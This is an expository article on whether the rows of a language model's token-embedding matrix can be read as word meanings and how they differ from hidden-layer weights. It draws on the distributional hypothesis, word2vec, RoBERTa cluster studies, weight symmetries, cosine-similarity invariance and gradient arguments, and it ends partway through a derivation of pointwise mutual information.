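# Can the rows of a token-embedding matrix be read as word meanings, and how do they differ from hidden-layer weights?

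## The token-embedding matrix, hidden-layer weights and what reading a row claims

A language model's token-embedding matrix is a table of learned numbers with one row for each token in the model's fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a symbol or a single byte. The model takes in text by looking up the row for each token. People who study or explain these models often treat a row as the meaning of its word, and say that the row for "cat" lies near the row for "dog" because cats and dogs are alike. Far fewer would describe a row from the weight matrices deeper in the model this way, although the same training process sets all of these numbers together. Whether this distinction makes sense depends on what the rows do in the model's computation and on what people are claiming when they call a row a meaning.

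### From text to a prediction

Suppose a model is given the words "The cat is walking in the" and predicts the next token. A separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary. These six words are common enough that each would probably be a single token, while rarer words are split into pieces. Many tokenizers have separate entries for "cat", "Cat" and "cat" with a space in front, and each entry has its own row of the embedding matrix.

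If the vocabulary has V tokens and the model works with vectors of d numbers, the embedding matrix E has V rows and d columns, and token number i gets row i. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (Grindrod and Grindrod, 2025) uses the open model RoBERTa-base as its test case. That model's matrix has 50,265 rows of 768 numbers, or about 38.6 million numbers in all. RoBERTa fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, but its embedding matrix works the same way. The model looks up a row directly, though multiplying E by a vector with a 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else would give the same result. The lookup doesn't depend on the surrounding text, so "cat" has the same row in a story about pets and in a manual of Unix commands.

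The six rows are the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector of d numbers at each position in the text. Many designs first add a vector for the position to each row. Every layer computes something from the vectors in the stream and adds the result back in. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the arithmetic for models that predict the next token. Attention carries information between positions. For the final "the" in the example, an attention head uses learned matrices to compute one weight for each position so far, multiplies the vectors at those positions by further learned matrices, and sums the results in proportion to the weights. Something derived from "cat" and "walking" can reach the last position this way.

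The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. In its basic form it computes

W_out f(W_in x)

where x is the vector at that position, which most models rescale beforehand, and f is a simple non-linear function that acts on one number at a time. Between the two matrices sit m neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by its own d input weights, sums the products and passes the sum through f. The number that comes out fixes how much of the neuron's d output weights the layer adds to the residual stream.

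After the last layer, the unembedding matrix U turns the vector at the final position into V scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials to give probabilities. In a reasonably well-trained model, "bedroom" gets a much higher probability than "of".

A token's row in E is its static vector. The vector at the token's position after some layers is a contextual vector, and for "cat" it will differ between the pet story and the Unix manual. Writers often refer to "the embedding of a word" without specifying which vector they mean, and evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the other.

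The word "row" needs some care too, because software libraries and papers lay out the same matrices differently. With x as a column vector, as in the formula above, the shapes are these:

| Matrix | Shape | One row | One column |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | V by d | one token's static vector | one coordinate, across all tokens |
| W_in | m by d | one neuron's input weights | the weights of all neurons on one coordinate |
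| W_out | d by m | what all neurons contribute to one coordinate | one neuron's output weights |
| U | V by d | the weights that produce one token's score | the weights of all tokens' scores on one coordinate |

The natural counterpart of an embedding row is a row of W_in but a column of W_out. Ferrando and colleagues write x as a row vector and multiply from the other side, so in their layout a neuron's input weights are a column and its output weights are a row. The computation is the same, but anyone who compares rows across papers without checking the layout may be comparing one neuron's weights with a set containing one weight from every neuron.

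### How rows came to be read as meanings

The habit of reading rows as word meanings is older than the transformer. Its usual justification is the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. In *Distributional Structure*, Harris (1954) argued for it using the words "oculist", "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". As one collects more English sentences, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear in almost the same contexts, except in unusual sentences such as one explaining that one is a fancier name for the other. "Lawyer" shares some of those contexts but lacks many, since sentences about eye examinations rarely have a lawyer performing them. Harris concluded that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution".

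This is only a correlation about how far apart two words are, and it gives no method for storing what any single word means. In the same article, Harris denied that every word has a single or central meaning, and he held that linguistic form and meaning have similar but not identical structures.

The British linguist J. R. Firth is also regularly cited, for the line "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". In *What company do words keep?*, Brunila and LaViolette (2022) reread Harris and Firth and found that their theories were quite different. Harris wanted to describe language without appealing to meaning or history. Firth thought the company of other words was one mode of meaning among several, and he started from the whole situation in which people speak, including objects and bystanders. Brunila and LaViolette also found that most word-vector papers of the 1990s cited neither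 man. Citations became common after 2013, when the vectors already worked, and Brunila and LaViolette suspect that the field was using them to gain some theoretical authority.

In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003), Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues wanted to predict words in sequences that nobody had written before. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^50 different sequences of ten words, so a model that only counts sequences will constantly be given ones it has no count for. They used a matrix with one row for each word, and these rows were the input to a small neural network. The vocabulary had some 17,000 words, and each row had 30, 60 or 100 numbers. Training adjusted the rows and the network together. A training sentence like "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should also raise the probability of "A dog was running in a room", because "cat" and "dog" should have nearby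 rows and the network is a smooth function, which gives similar outputs for similar inputs.

In "A Neural Probabilistic Language Model", giving similar words nearby rows was a means to better prediction, and "similar" covered grammatical role as well as meaning. The unequal treatment of the matrices already shows in the paper's terms. Bengio and colleagues call the rows of the input table "word feature vectors" and the next matrix simply "hidden layer weights", yet they remark that the word features also form a hidden layer, one without a non-linearity. Their output matrix also has one row per word, but they don't call those rows feature vectors.

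Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) introduced word2vec in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, objecting that many language systems treated words as bare indices with no notion of similarity. They offered two simple models. One predicts a word from its neighbours and the other predicts the neighbours from the word, as *A Survey of Neural Network Techniques for Feature Extraction from Text* (2017) summarises them. The prediction task was only a way to produce the word vectors. Training on 1.6 billion words took less than a day, and the quality of the vectors was measured on a word-similarity task. Later that year Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, wrote that such vectors capture "precise syntactic and semantic word relationships", but noted that the meanings of "Air" and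 "Canada" do not easily combine into the meaning of the airline's name.

It was natural to ask what the rows meant in word2vec, because they were the entire product. In a transformer, the table is only the first step. RoBERTa-base, for example, has twelve layers after it, which can leave unused, overwrite or build on what the rows contain. Findings about word2vec make it plausible that a transformer's rows hold something similar, but confirming this requires testing the transformer's own rows.

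### Meaning without settling reference

For the rows, "meaning" covers similarity and use, that is, which words resemble each other and how they behave in sentences. Whether such vectors also refer to things in the world is disputed. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation between linguistic forms and what speakers intend to communicate, and argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn it. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable and learns that "coconut" and "mango" occur in similar messages, but could not pick out a coconut if it saw one. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that meaning comes largely from a concept's role among other concepts. "Justice" has no object to point at, and what makes something a postage stamp is its connection with payment, letters and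 delivery, not its appearance. Another reply, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to Mandelkern and Linzen, is that a model may inherit reference from the community whose texts it learned from, much as people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having been near it. The field remains split, but Bender and Koller accept that word vectors capture lexical similarity, so findings about similarity in the rows are compatible with either side.

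### Lexical entries or placeholders

There are two ways to understand a row within that narrower sense of meaning. On the lexical-entry reading, the row stores information about the word's meaning, roughly as a dictionary entry does, and later layers select from it and adjust it to the context. On the placeholder reading, the row only identifies the token, and later layers supply the meaning. Grindrod and Grindrod connect this choice to an old argument in the philosophy of language about how much of a word's meaning on a given occasion comes from a fixed word meaning and how much from the context. The most extreme position in that argument is "meaning eliminativism", the view that fixed word meanings are redundant. The psychologist Jeffrey Elman held a view close to this. Piantadosi and Hill describe him as holding that a word's meaning is the effect the word has on other mental states.

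The placeholder reading has some plausibility. Later layers must be able to distinguish one token from another, and any set of sufficiently distinct codes would make that possible. Much of what a word contributes depends on its neighbours, which become available only once attention has run. Grindrod and Grindrod also point out that a row in RoBERTa-base has 768 numbers, while the attention and feed-forward layers have tens of millions. That comparison is somewhat lopsided, because all tokens share the layers, while each row serves only one token. The table as a whole is also large, at 38.6 million numbers.

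One reason to read the rows as lexical entries is that some information about a word, such as that a cat is an animal, is useful in nearly every sentence where the word occurs. Training can put that information in the row, where it is available from the first layer on. The argument of Bengio and colleagues gives a reason to store it there, because what the model learns about one word then carries over to words with similar rows. The two readings are the ends of a scale. The rows might hold spelling and grammar but little meaning, or the meanings of some words but not others.

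### Four questions about the rows

Much of the disagreement about rows comes from treating four questions as one.

Recovery is the easiest to test. It means working out from the rows alone that "cat" names an animal, or that "horrible" is unpleasant. An investigator can group the rows into clusters and inspect them, or train a small classifier to predict such a property from a row.

A stricter test is whether words with similar meanings have rows that lie close together. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two rows. It equals the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for rows that point the same way, 0 for rows at right angles and −1 for rows that point in opposite directions. Rows can pass the recovery test and still do badly on this one. If the difference between animals and tools occupies one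 direction out of 768, a classifier can find it easily even though the other 767 directions largely determine the cosine.

The model, as opposed to the investigator, uses the semantic structure in the rows if its outputs depend on that structure. To test this, one has to change the rows and see what happens to the predictions.

Whether a model depends on structure in its embedding rows is a separate question from whether that structure is necessary. A model might depend on it only because it was trained with it, while a second model, trained from the start on rows without any such structure, might learn to do the same work in later layers and predict just as well.

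The study by Grindrod and Grindrod shows how easily one can move from recovering information from the rows to assuming that the model uses it. They sorted the rows of RoBERTa-base into 200 clusters with k-means, which groups nearby vectors, and inspected them by hand. They discounted 74 as symbols, word fragments or very small groups. Another 67 had a clear semantic theme, such as body parts, clothing, family relations or military terms. They then compared the clusters with people's ratings of words for five attributes, including pleasantness and concreteness. Cluster 172, which centres on words like "horrible" and "disgusting", contains 340 words with a pleasantness rating. Of these, 270 (79 per cent) fall in the three most unpleasant of eight bands, compared with 18 per cent of all the rated words. None of 100,000 random samples of the same size had a distribution nearly as lopsided. In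 total, 73 of the 200 clusters departed from chance on at least one attribute. Grindrod and Grindrod warn that a cluster may reflect some correlate of the attribute instead. That is a fair worry about any single cluster, but it would be hard to explain the whole pattern by spelling and grammar.

Semantic information can be recovered from the rows, which refutes the idea that they contain none. Grindrod and Grindrod also conclude that language models "require a lexical store" to process text, but their experiments cannot show this because they never changed a row or measured a prediction.

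Clusters in the rows do not show that a model uses the structure they reveal. In a hypothetical model, the pleasantness of words could lie along a single direction of the rows, and every matrix that takes the residual stream as input, including U, could map that direction to zero. A cluster analysis would separate the pleasant words from the unpleasant ones, but erasing the direction from every row would change no prediction (leaving aside the rescaling step, which complicates the picture slightly). A real model is unlikely to be so extreme, but its rows can still contain structure that the input side does not use. In RoBERTa, for instance, one matrix serves as both E and U, so the rows may hold semantic structure because the output scores depend on it, whether or not the first layers use it. Clusters look the same in either case. To tell the cases apart, one would have to alter the rows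 only at the input and compare the predictions. To justify the word "require", one would have to train a model that never had the structure.

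## Why an embedding row has a label and a hidden-layer row does not

Grindrod and Grindrod could recognise a cluster of military terms among RoBERTa's embedding rows because each row belongs to a known token. Someone who clustered the rows of a feed-forward matrix would get groups of neurons, with no list to identify them. This difference comes from how people build the models and exists before any training. It largely explains why people treat embedding rows as word meanings, though it justifies doing so less than one might think.

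### A weight that is also an activation

Consider a model with four tokens and vectors of two numbers. The rows of E are (2, 1) for "cat", (2, 0) for "dog", (−1, 2) for "the" and (0, −1) for "of". Since "dog" is token number 2, its one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the second place and 0 everywhere else, is (0, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying this vector by E gives

0·(2, 1) + 1·(2, 0) + 0·(−1, 2) + 0·(0, −1) = (2, 0)

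which is the second row, the same one that a direct lookup fetches.

The pair (2, 0) is therefore both a row of weights and an activation. Training set its two numbers, and the lookup puts that exact vector into the residual stream whenever the text contains "dog".

These vectors then go into a small hidden layer with three neurons. Here f is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged.

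| Token | Row of E | Neuron 1, weights (1, 1) | Neuron 2, weights (1, −1) | Neuron 3, weights (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| the | (−1, 2) | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| of | (0, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every neuron's weights multiply every token's vector, so the row (1, 1) in W_in doesn't belong to "cat", "of" or any other particular token. The lookup never puts that row into the stream either. Neuron 3 responds only to "the", and someone could reasonably name it after that word, but they would have to run all four tokens through the layer to find this out. Deeper in a real model, they would have to run whole texts, because the vectors that arrive there depend on context.

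A column of W_out is this layer's closest counterpart to an embedding row. If neuron 3 had the value 1 and the other two had 0, the layer would add neuron 3's column to the stream, much as a one-hot vector picks out a row of E. One can think of E as the output weights of an imaginary layer with one neuron per token, where exactly one neuron is on at each position. In a real feed-forward layer, several neurons are usually on together, and nobody decided beforehand what would turn each of them on.

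### Where the labels come from

The labels come from the tokenizer, whose fixed list pairs the string "dog" with the number 2. If someone swapped the "cat" and "dog" rows of E and changed nothing else, the model would process every sentence about dogs as if it were about cats. If they also swapped the two entries in the tokenizer's list and the two matching rows of U, everything would work as before. So the number 2 is arbitrary, but each row has to stay paired with its piece of text. The tokenizer's list stores that pairing outside the network, where people can read it.

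A row's label identifies its token but is no evidence of what the row contains, because an embedding matrix has the same labels before training, when its values are random, as it does afterward. The label does make the contents much easier to investigate. For example, because the label "horrible" is also an English word, researchers can compare its row with people's ratings of the word.

No such list exists for neurons. Suppose the columns of W_out in the example are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). For "cat" the three neurons have the values 3, 1 and 0, so the layer's output is

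3·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) + 0·(1, 1) = (3, 1)

Exchange neurons 1 and 3, moving both their rows in W_in and their columns in W_out. The values are now 0, 1 and 3, and the output is

0·(1, 1) + 1·(0, 1) + 3·(1, 0) = (3, 1)

This works for any number of neurons in any order. If P is a matrix that reorders the neurons, then

W_out Pᵀ f(P W_in x) = W_out f(W_in x)

because f treats each number separately and in the same way, so it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after it. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey changes to the weights that leave a network's outputs the same, and trace this one to work by Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. A layer with m neurons has m! possible orders. One can also reorder each feed-forward layer independently of the rest, as *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) points out. "Neuron 1,204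 in layer 7" is just a position in one particular file, and two separately trained models have no reason to put similar neurons in the same position.

### Distinct units without labels

Reordering is almost the only change one can make to neurons without changing the outputs. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 1 and 0. If we replace them with two mixtures, one receiving the sum of those inputs, 0, and the other their difference, 2, ReLU leaves both values unchanged. Undoing the mixture then gives 1 and −1 instead of the original 1 and 0. A function that acts on each number separately ties the computation to these particular neurons. Researchers call such a set of coordinates a privileged basis.

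Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights doesn't change the network's output, so the length of the neuron's input row is arbitrary, though its direction isn't. With GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU, this rescaling does change the output, and only reordering the neurons leaves it the same, according to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025). A neuron therefore comes without a label, but it keeps its identity through any reordering, so an investigator can single it out, test it and give it a name that still applies afterward.

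Rows of attention matrices can lack an identity as well as a label. An attention head multiplies the stream by a query matrix and a key matrix, and only the dot products of the resulting queries and keys affect its attention weights. No function acts on the individual coordinates before the dot product. One can therefore multiply the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose without changing any attention weight. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes this freedom and a similar one for the matrices that carry a head's output, and notes that some ways of encoding position restrict them.

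### Image filters and the columns of E

Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) observe in *Visualizing Weights* that people often print the first-layer weights of vision models as pictures but rarely look at the later ones. First-layer weights connect directly to the red, green and blue values of pixels. A later weight connects two neurons, and one can't interpret it without knowing what both of them respond to. They compare the task to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where one has to name the values in the registers to keep track of them. One neuron in their image network responds to cars, and its weights favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. They could see this only after generating images to show what the weights at each position respond to.

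An image filter corresponds to a column of the embedding matrix E. The reason filters are readable therefore does not carry over to rows, even though both sit at the edge of the network. A filter contains one unit's weights on many labelled inputs, just as a column contains one coordinate's weights on all the labelled inputs. A row corresponds to the weights that all the filters place on a single pixel value, and nobody reads those as the meaning of the pixel. There is more reason to read a row as the meaning of its token, because exactly one token is present at each position and its row enters the network alone, whereas a vision model always receives many pixels together.

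The lookup does not make the columns of E distinct units like filters, even though one can list the tokens with the largest values in each column. A filter is a distinct unit because a non-linear function acts directly on its output, and no such function acts on the individual coordinates after a lookup. Nobody outside the model assigned a topic to coordinate 5, and nothing in the lookup distinguishes it from a mixture of coordinates 5 and 6. How freely coordinates can be mixed depends on what comes after E, and this freedom matters a great deal for measuring similarity between rows.

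### Angles that the training objective leaves open

Word2vec and its relatives have the simplest arrangement, with one matrix E for words and another matrix C for context words. The model's output depends only on dot products between a row of E and a row of C. Multiplying E by any invertible matrix and C by that matrix's inverse transpose leaves all the dot products unchanged.

Suppose two words have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) in E. Their dot product is 1 − 1 = 0, so their cosine similarity is 0. A context word with the vector (3, 2) gives them the scores 5 and 1. Suppose we now multiply the first column of E by 3 and divide the first column of C by 3. The rows become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the context vector becomes (1, 2). The scores are still 5 and 1, and every other score in the model is also unchanged. But the dot product of the two rows is now 9 − 1 = 8, and each row has length √10,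 so their cosine similarity is 0.8. If we had instead divided the first column of E by 3 and multiplied the first column of C by 3, it would have been −0.8.

So two models with identical outputs can give different cosine similarities for the same two words. But a linear classifier can recover the same information from either model's rows. If a classifier works on the old rows, dividing its first weight by 3 makes it work equally well on the new ones. Any invertible linear change to the rows preserves what a linear classifier can recover, though it can alter the distances between them.

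Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, measured how much rescaling the columns of an embedding matrix can change its agreement with human similarity ratings. They used 300-dimensional vectors from GloVe, a method similar to word2vec, and found a rank correlation of 0.371 between the vectors' cosines and the ratings in a test called SimLex-999. They then searched for the column scalings that gave the highest correlation and reached 0.560, though the GloVe objective has the same value for the original and rescaled vectors. As they acknowledge, 0.560 overstates the correlation to expect on new words, because they fitted and tested the scalings on the same ratings. The original vectors also scored towards the upper end of the range they got from random scalings, so training apparently found a better scaling than chance would give,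 even though the objective doesn't favour any particular one.

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024), the best-known warning about cosines, studies linear recommender models, which use the product of two matrices to predict which items a user will like from the items the user has already chosen. If training penalises large weights only in the product, one can stretch any column of one matrix and shrink the matching column of the other without changing the predictions or the penalty, but this can change the cosines between items. When each vector has as many numbers as there are items, one permitted rescaling makes the cosine between every two different items exactly 0, so each item is similar only to itself. In a simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups, with vectors of 50 numbers, three permitted rescalings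 gave very different similarities between items.

If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, as ordinary weight decay does, the cosines are unique. Tripling a column in one matrix and dividing the matching column in the other by 3 multiplies the first column's penalty by 9 and divides the second's by 9, so only one scaling minimizes the total. The embeddings can still be rotated, but rotation doesn't change the angles between them. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique cosines are good measures of meaning. They expect deep models to have similar or worse problems, but they didn't test any.

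Even without a penalty, training tends to lead to a particular scaling. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps the difference EᵀE − CᵀC constant, a known result that Singh (2026) recalls in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*. If both matrices start close to zero, the difference stays close to zero, and when the two products are equal, the vectors are determined up to a rotation. Calling trained vectors "arbitrary" is therefore a little strong. But their angles depend on the starting values, the penalty and the optimiser as well as on the text, so one can't assume without checking that they measure similarity of meaning.

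In *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) accepts the mathematics of Steck and colleagues but attributes the problem to the training objective. Bouhsine proposes keeping every row at length 1 throughout training, because stretching the columns would then violate that constraint. Normalising the rows after training does not fix the problem, because the stretching has already changed their directions.

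The proof skips a step. Multiplying the columns of (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 by 3/√5 and 1/√5 leaves both lengths at 1 but again changes the cosine from 0 to 0.8. The conclusion still holds for realistic vocabularies, because no stretch of the columns could preserve the lengths of thousands of rows pointing in varied directions. But it covers only stretches along the existing columns. Apart from rotation, a general invertible map of vectors with 768 numbers has 295,296 free parameters, and fixing the lengths of 50,265 rows imposes only 50,265 conditions. A word2vec-style model with a table the size of RoBERTa's could therefore keep every row at length 1 while the angles between rows changed.

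### What identical predictions determine

How much of a model's inside do its predictions determine? Researchers call this the problem of identifiability, and for the last step of a language model they have a fairly clean answer. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, state it as a theorem that they credit to Roeder and others. Let h be the final hidden vector for some text in one model, and let u_y be the row of U for token y. Write h′ and u′_y for the same things in a second model with vectors of the same size. If the two models give every token the same probability after every text, then the log-ratios of those probabilities also agree, which means that

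h·(u_y − u_z) = h′·(u′_y − u′_z)

for any tokens y and z. Fix z and choose d other tokens whose difference vectors point in d independent directions. This gives d linear equations, and solving them expresses h as a fixed matrix times h′. The theorem also requires that the final hidden vectors and the differences between rows of U each span all d dimensions in one of the models, which Nielsen and colleagues call the diversity condition. The fixed matrix is then invertible, and the differences between rows of U correspond through its inverse transpose.

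A linear classifier can therefore find the same information in the final vectors of either model. The cosines between vectors can differ from one model to the other, because the matrix need not be a rotation. *All or None* (2024) extends the analysis to models that fail the diversity condition, where even non-linear distortions are possible.

However, the theorem gives little support to reading rows of E. It concerns the final hidden vector and U, whatever the architecture or number of layers below them. It applies to the input rows only when one matrix serves as both E and U. It also requires exactly equal predictions, which separately trained models never have. Nielsen and colleagues point to earlier constructions of models whose predictions are arbitrarily close in KL divergence, the measure of difference that ordinary training in effect minimises, but whose vectors no linear map can bring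 close together. In their own experiments on images, they trained a small model to match a larger one's probabilities by this measure, but the small model did not preserve concepts that a linear classifier could find in the larger one.

### Transformers allow rotations but not free stretching

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied the invertible-map argument to two small trained image networks. Cain inserted an invertible matrix before the last linear layer and put its inverse into that layer's weights. The predictions stayed the same, but cosines between hidden vectors changed by an average of 0.13 in one network and 0.05 in the other. Lists of ten nearest neighbours also changed, by the equivalent of one or two replacements per list. This result does not fully carry over to a transformer's embedding rows. Cain's vectors went straight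 into a linear layer, but in most current language models they first go through a normalisation step, which removes most of the freedom to insert such a matrix without changing the predictions.

The common form is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square and so gives every vector the same length. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so rotating and then normalising gives the same result as normalising and then rotating. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, used this fact to prove that one can rotate a whole transformer. In the layout used here, with Q as the rotation, one replaces each row e of E with Qe, W_in with W_in Qᵀ, W_out with QW_out and U with UQᵀ, and treats the attention matrices in the same way. Every vector x in the stream becomes Qx. Each layer undoes the rotation on the way in and reapplies it on the way out, and U undoes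 it at the end. (Reflections also work.)

Stretching fails because it changes the result of normalisation in a way that no fixed matrix can correct afterwards. Tripling the first coordinate of (1, 1) gives (3, 1). Normalising that to length 1 and then dividing the first coordinate by 3 gives about (0.32, 0.32), while normalising (1, 1) directly gives about (0.71, 0.71). The same steps leave (0, 1) unchanged but shrink (1, 0) to a third of its proper length. A later matrix could correct this if every vector shrank by the same factor, but the factor depends on the vector's direction. *DOTResize* (2025) has to work around this problem because its compression method uses general invertible matrices. It splits each matrix into a rotation, which it applies before the normalisation, and a remainder, which it applies afterwards.

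The rotation result has practical uses. Ashkboos and colleagues rotated models so that the least important directions of the stream lined up with single coordinates, then deleted those coordinates. This removed up to 25 per cent of LLAMA-2 70B's parameters, including embeddings, while keeping 99 per cent of its performance on tasks it had not been specifically trained for. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same invariance to run models with 4-bit numbers.

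Rotations preserve angles, so the cosine between two embedding rows in an RMSNorm transformer can't be changed by arbitrary stretching, as it can in word2vec. But RMSNorm often has a learned scale for each coordinate, and one has to absorb these scales into the next matrix before rotating. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues handle this by subtracting each row's mean from E in advance.

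If a model applies LayerNorm before every use of the residual stream and has a separate unembedding matrix U, cosines between its raw embedding rows can be arbitrary unless one first subtracts each row's mean. For example, two tokens with rows (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2) have a cosine of 0. Adding 10 to every coordinate of both rows raises the cosine to 0.99 but changes no output, because each LayerNorm subtracts the 10 again.

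The architecture also gives the columns of E no identity, because a rotation replaces each column with a mixture of the old ones and the model works just as well. Trained models can still have special coordinates, because the optimiser's steps can depend on the coordinates used. Adam, which is widely used to train language models, scales the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's own gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to that weight). On the first step only the signs matter, so the gradient (3, 4) leads to a step along (1, 1), which is not parallel to the gradient. If the coordinates are rotated so that the same gradient is (5, 0), the step is along (1, 0), which is parallel to it.

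Singh tested this with copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent, but Adam made them diverge at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56 per cent. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) links optimisers like Adam to extreme values in a few coordinates of transformers' hidden vectors, and reports that computing Adam's averages in a rotated basis largely removes them. Adam may therefore make a column of E distinct from other directions, but it doesn't give the column a label.

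### Fixed angles and the model's use of them

Even where the angle between two rows is a real property of the model, it may not match how similarly later layers treat the two tokens. Cosine similarity weighs all directions equally, while layers weigh some more than others. The earlier rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) have cosine 0. If an attention head multiplies its input by a matrix that triples the first coordinate, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with cosine 0.8. The arithmetic is the same as in the word2vec example, but here nothing undoes the stretch, because it is part of what the model computes. Another head might triple the second coordinate instead, which would make the cosine −0.8.

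Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, changed stream vectors in Llama 3.2 3B by a constant amount in different directions and found that some directions affected the output probabilities far more than others. Ashkboos and colleagues had pruned models by deleting the directions in which the stream vectors are smallest. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri improved on this method by also estimating how sensitive the output is to each direction. At a 30 per cent pruning rate, this reduced the KL divergence between the original and pruned models' predictions from 1.58 to 0.94. The reduction was much smaller for Mistral 7B, from 0.98 to 0.91, so the size of the stream vectors in a direction is, on its own, a better guide to that direction's importance in some models than in others.

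These experiments changed the stream between layers and didn't single out the rows of E. If the same holds for the rows, two rows that differ mainly in directions the model is insensitive to may have a low cosine similarity, even though replacing one with the other would hardly change the model's predictions.

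## What training writes into an embedding row

An embedding matrix starts out as random numbers, so any information its rows hold about words must come from training. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. The gradient determines the direction of each step. For an embedding row, the gradient has a simple form, which explains why the row comes to reflect the contexts of one token, but connecting those contexts to the token's meaning takes a further argument.

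### The gradients of a row and of a hidden matrix

Call the token at position s of a training text t_s, and the vector with which the model starts at that position v_s. This is the row of E for t_s, plus a position vector in some designs. Backpropagation, which computes gradients by working backwards from the predictions, produces an error signal δ_s for each position, namely the gradient of the loss with respect to v_s. The row e_α of a token α is part of v_s wherever t_s is α. If E and U are separate matrices, the row enters the computation nowhere else, and the chain rule gives

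gradient of e_α = Σ δ_s, summed over the positions where t_s = α

(In a shared matrix, the row's second use at the output adds a gradient of its own.)

For the hidden matrix W_in, let x_s be the vector that enters the layer at position s, and let g_s be the gradient of the loss with respect to W_in x_s. Then

gradient of W_in = Σ g_s x_sᵀ, summed over all positions

Consider the earlier four-token model and the two-word text "the dog". Suppose the error signals are (0.3, 0.2) at "the" and (−0.1, 0.4) at "dog". With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves the row for "the" from (−1, 2) to (−1.03, 1.98) and the row for "dog" from (2, 0) to (2.01, −0.04). The rows for "cat" and "of" stay where they are. Neuron 1 has the weights (1, 1). If its errors at the two positions are 0.5 and −0.2, its gradient is

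0.5·(−1, 2) − 0.2·(2, 0) = (−0.9, 1)

which mixes the vectors of both words. Over a whole corpus, the row for "dog" adds up error signals from the places where "dog" occurs, while the neuron adds up contributions from everywhere.

Both matrices follow the same update rule, error times input. The input to E is a one-hot vector, so each row gets updates only from positions where its token appears. A ReLU neuron can also have a fairly specialised training history, because it gets no gradient at positions where it is off. If it is on only in passages about ships, its weights will summarise those passages. But the passages that turn a neuron on are not fixed in advance and can change during training, whereas the row for "dog" gets its updates from occurrences of "dog" throughout.

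The error signal at a token depends on the words around it. In "The cat is walking in the bedroom", the signal at "cat" includes the model's error in predicting "is". It also includes errors in later predictions, because attention lets later positions use the vector at "cat". Two tokens that start with the same row and occur equally often in exactly the same contexts get the same gradient, so their rows stay identical to each other. Harris observed that meaning correlates with distribution, and training on text can in this way turn a token's distribution into a position in vector space. Rare tokens get few updates, so their rows stay closer to their random starting values.

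The gradient also limits the possibility, left open by cluster analyses, that the rows contain semantic structure that nothing later in the model uses. If all later matrices map a direction to zero, moving v_s in that direction doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component there and plain gradient descent can't write anything there. So if the input rows of a model with a separate U contain semantic structure, the loss must have been sensitive to the directions that hold it when training wrote it. Adam complicates this a little because its steps don't exactly follow the gradient. Later layers may also have since stopped using the structure, so finding out whether they still use it requires experiments on the finished model.

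### Word2vec and pointwise mutual information

We know much more precisely what the rows converge to in word2vec. For each pair of a word and a nearby context word in the text, the common form of the algorithm creates k false pairs by combining the same word with randomly drawn context words. It then adjusts the vectors so that the dot product of the word's row and the context word's vector distinguishes real pairs from false ones. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that this amounts to factorising a table of word statistics (writing it as a product of two smaller matrices).

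The argument is short. The sigmoid function turns the dot product into a probability that a pair is real, so the best dot product is the logarithm of the odds that it is real. Suppose the text has D pairs in total, and let n(w), n(c) and n(w, c) count the pairs with word w, with context word c and with both. There are n(w, c) real pairs of w and c, and on average k·n(w)·n(c)/D false ones. The logarithm of the ratio is

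log [n(w, c)·D / (n(w)·n(c))] − log k

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance.

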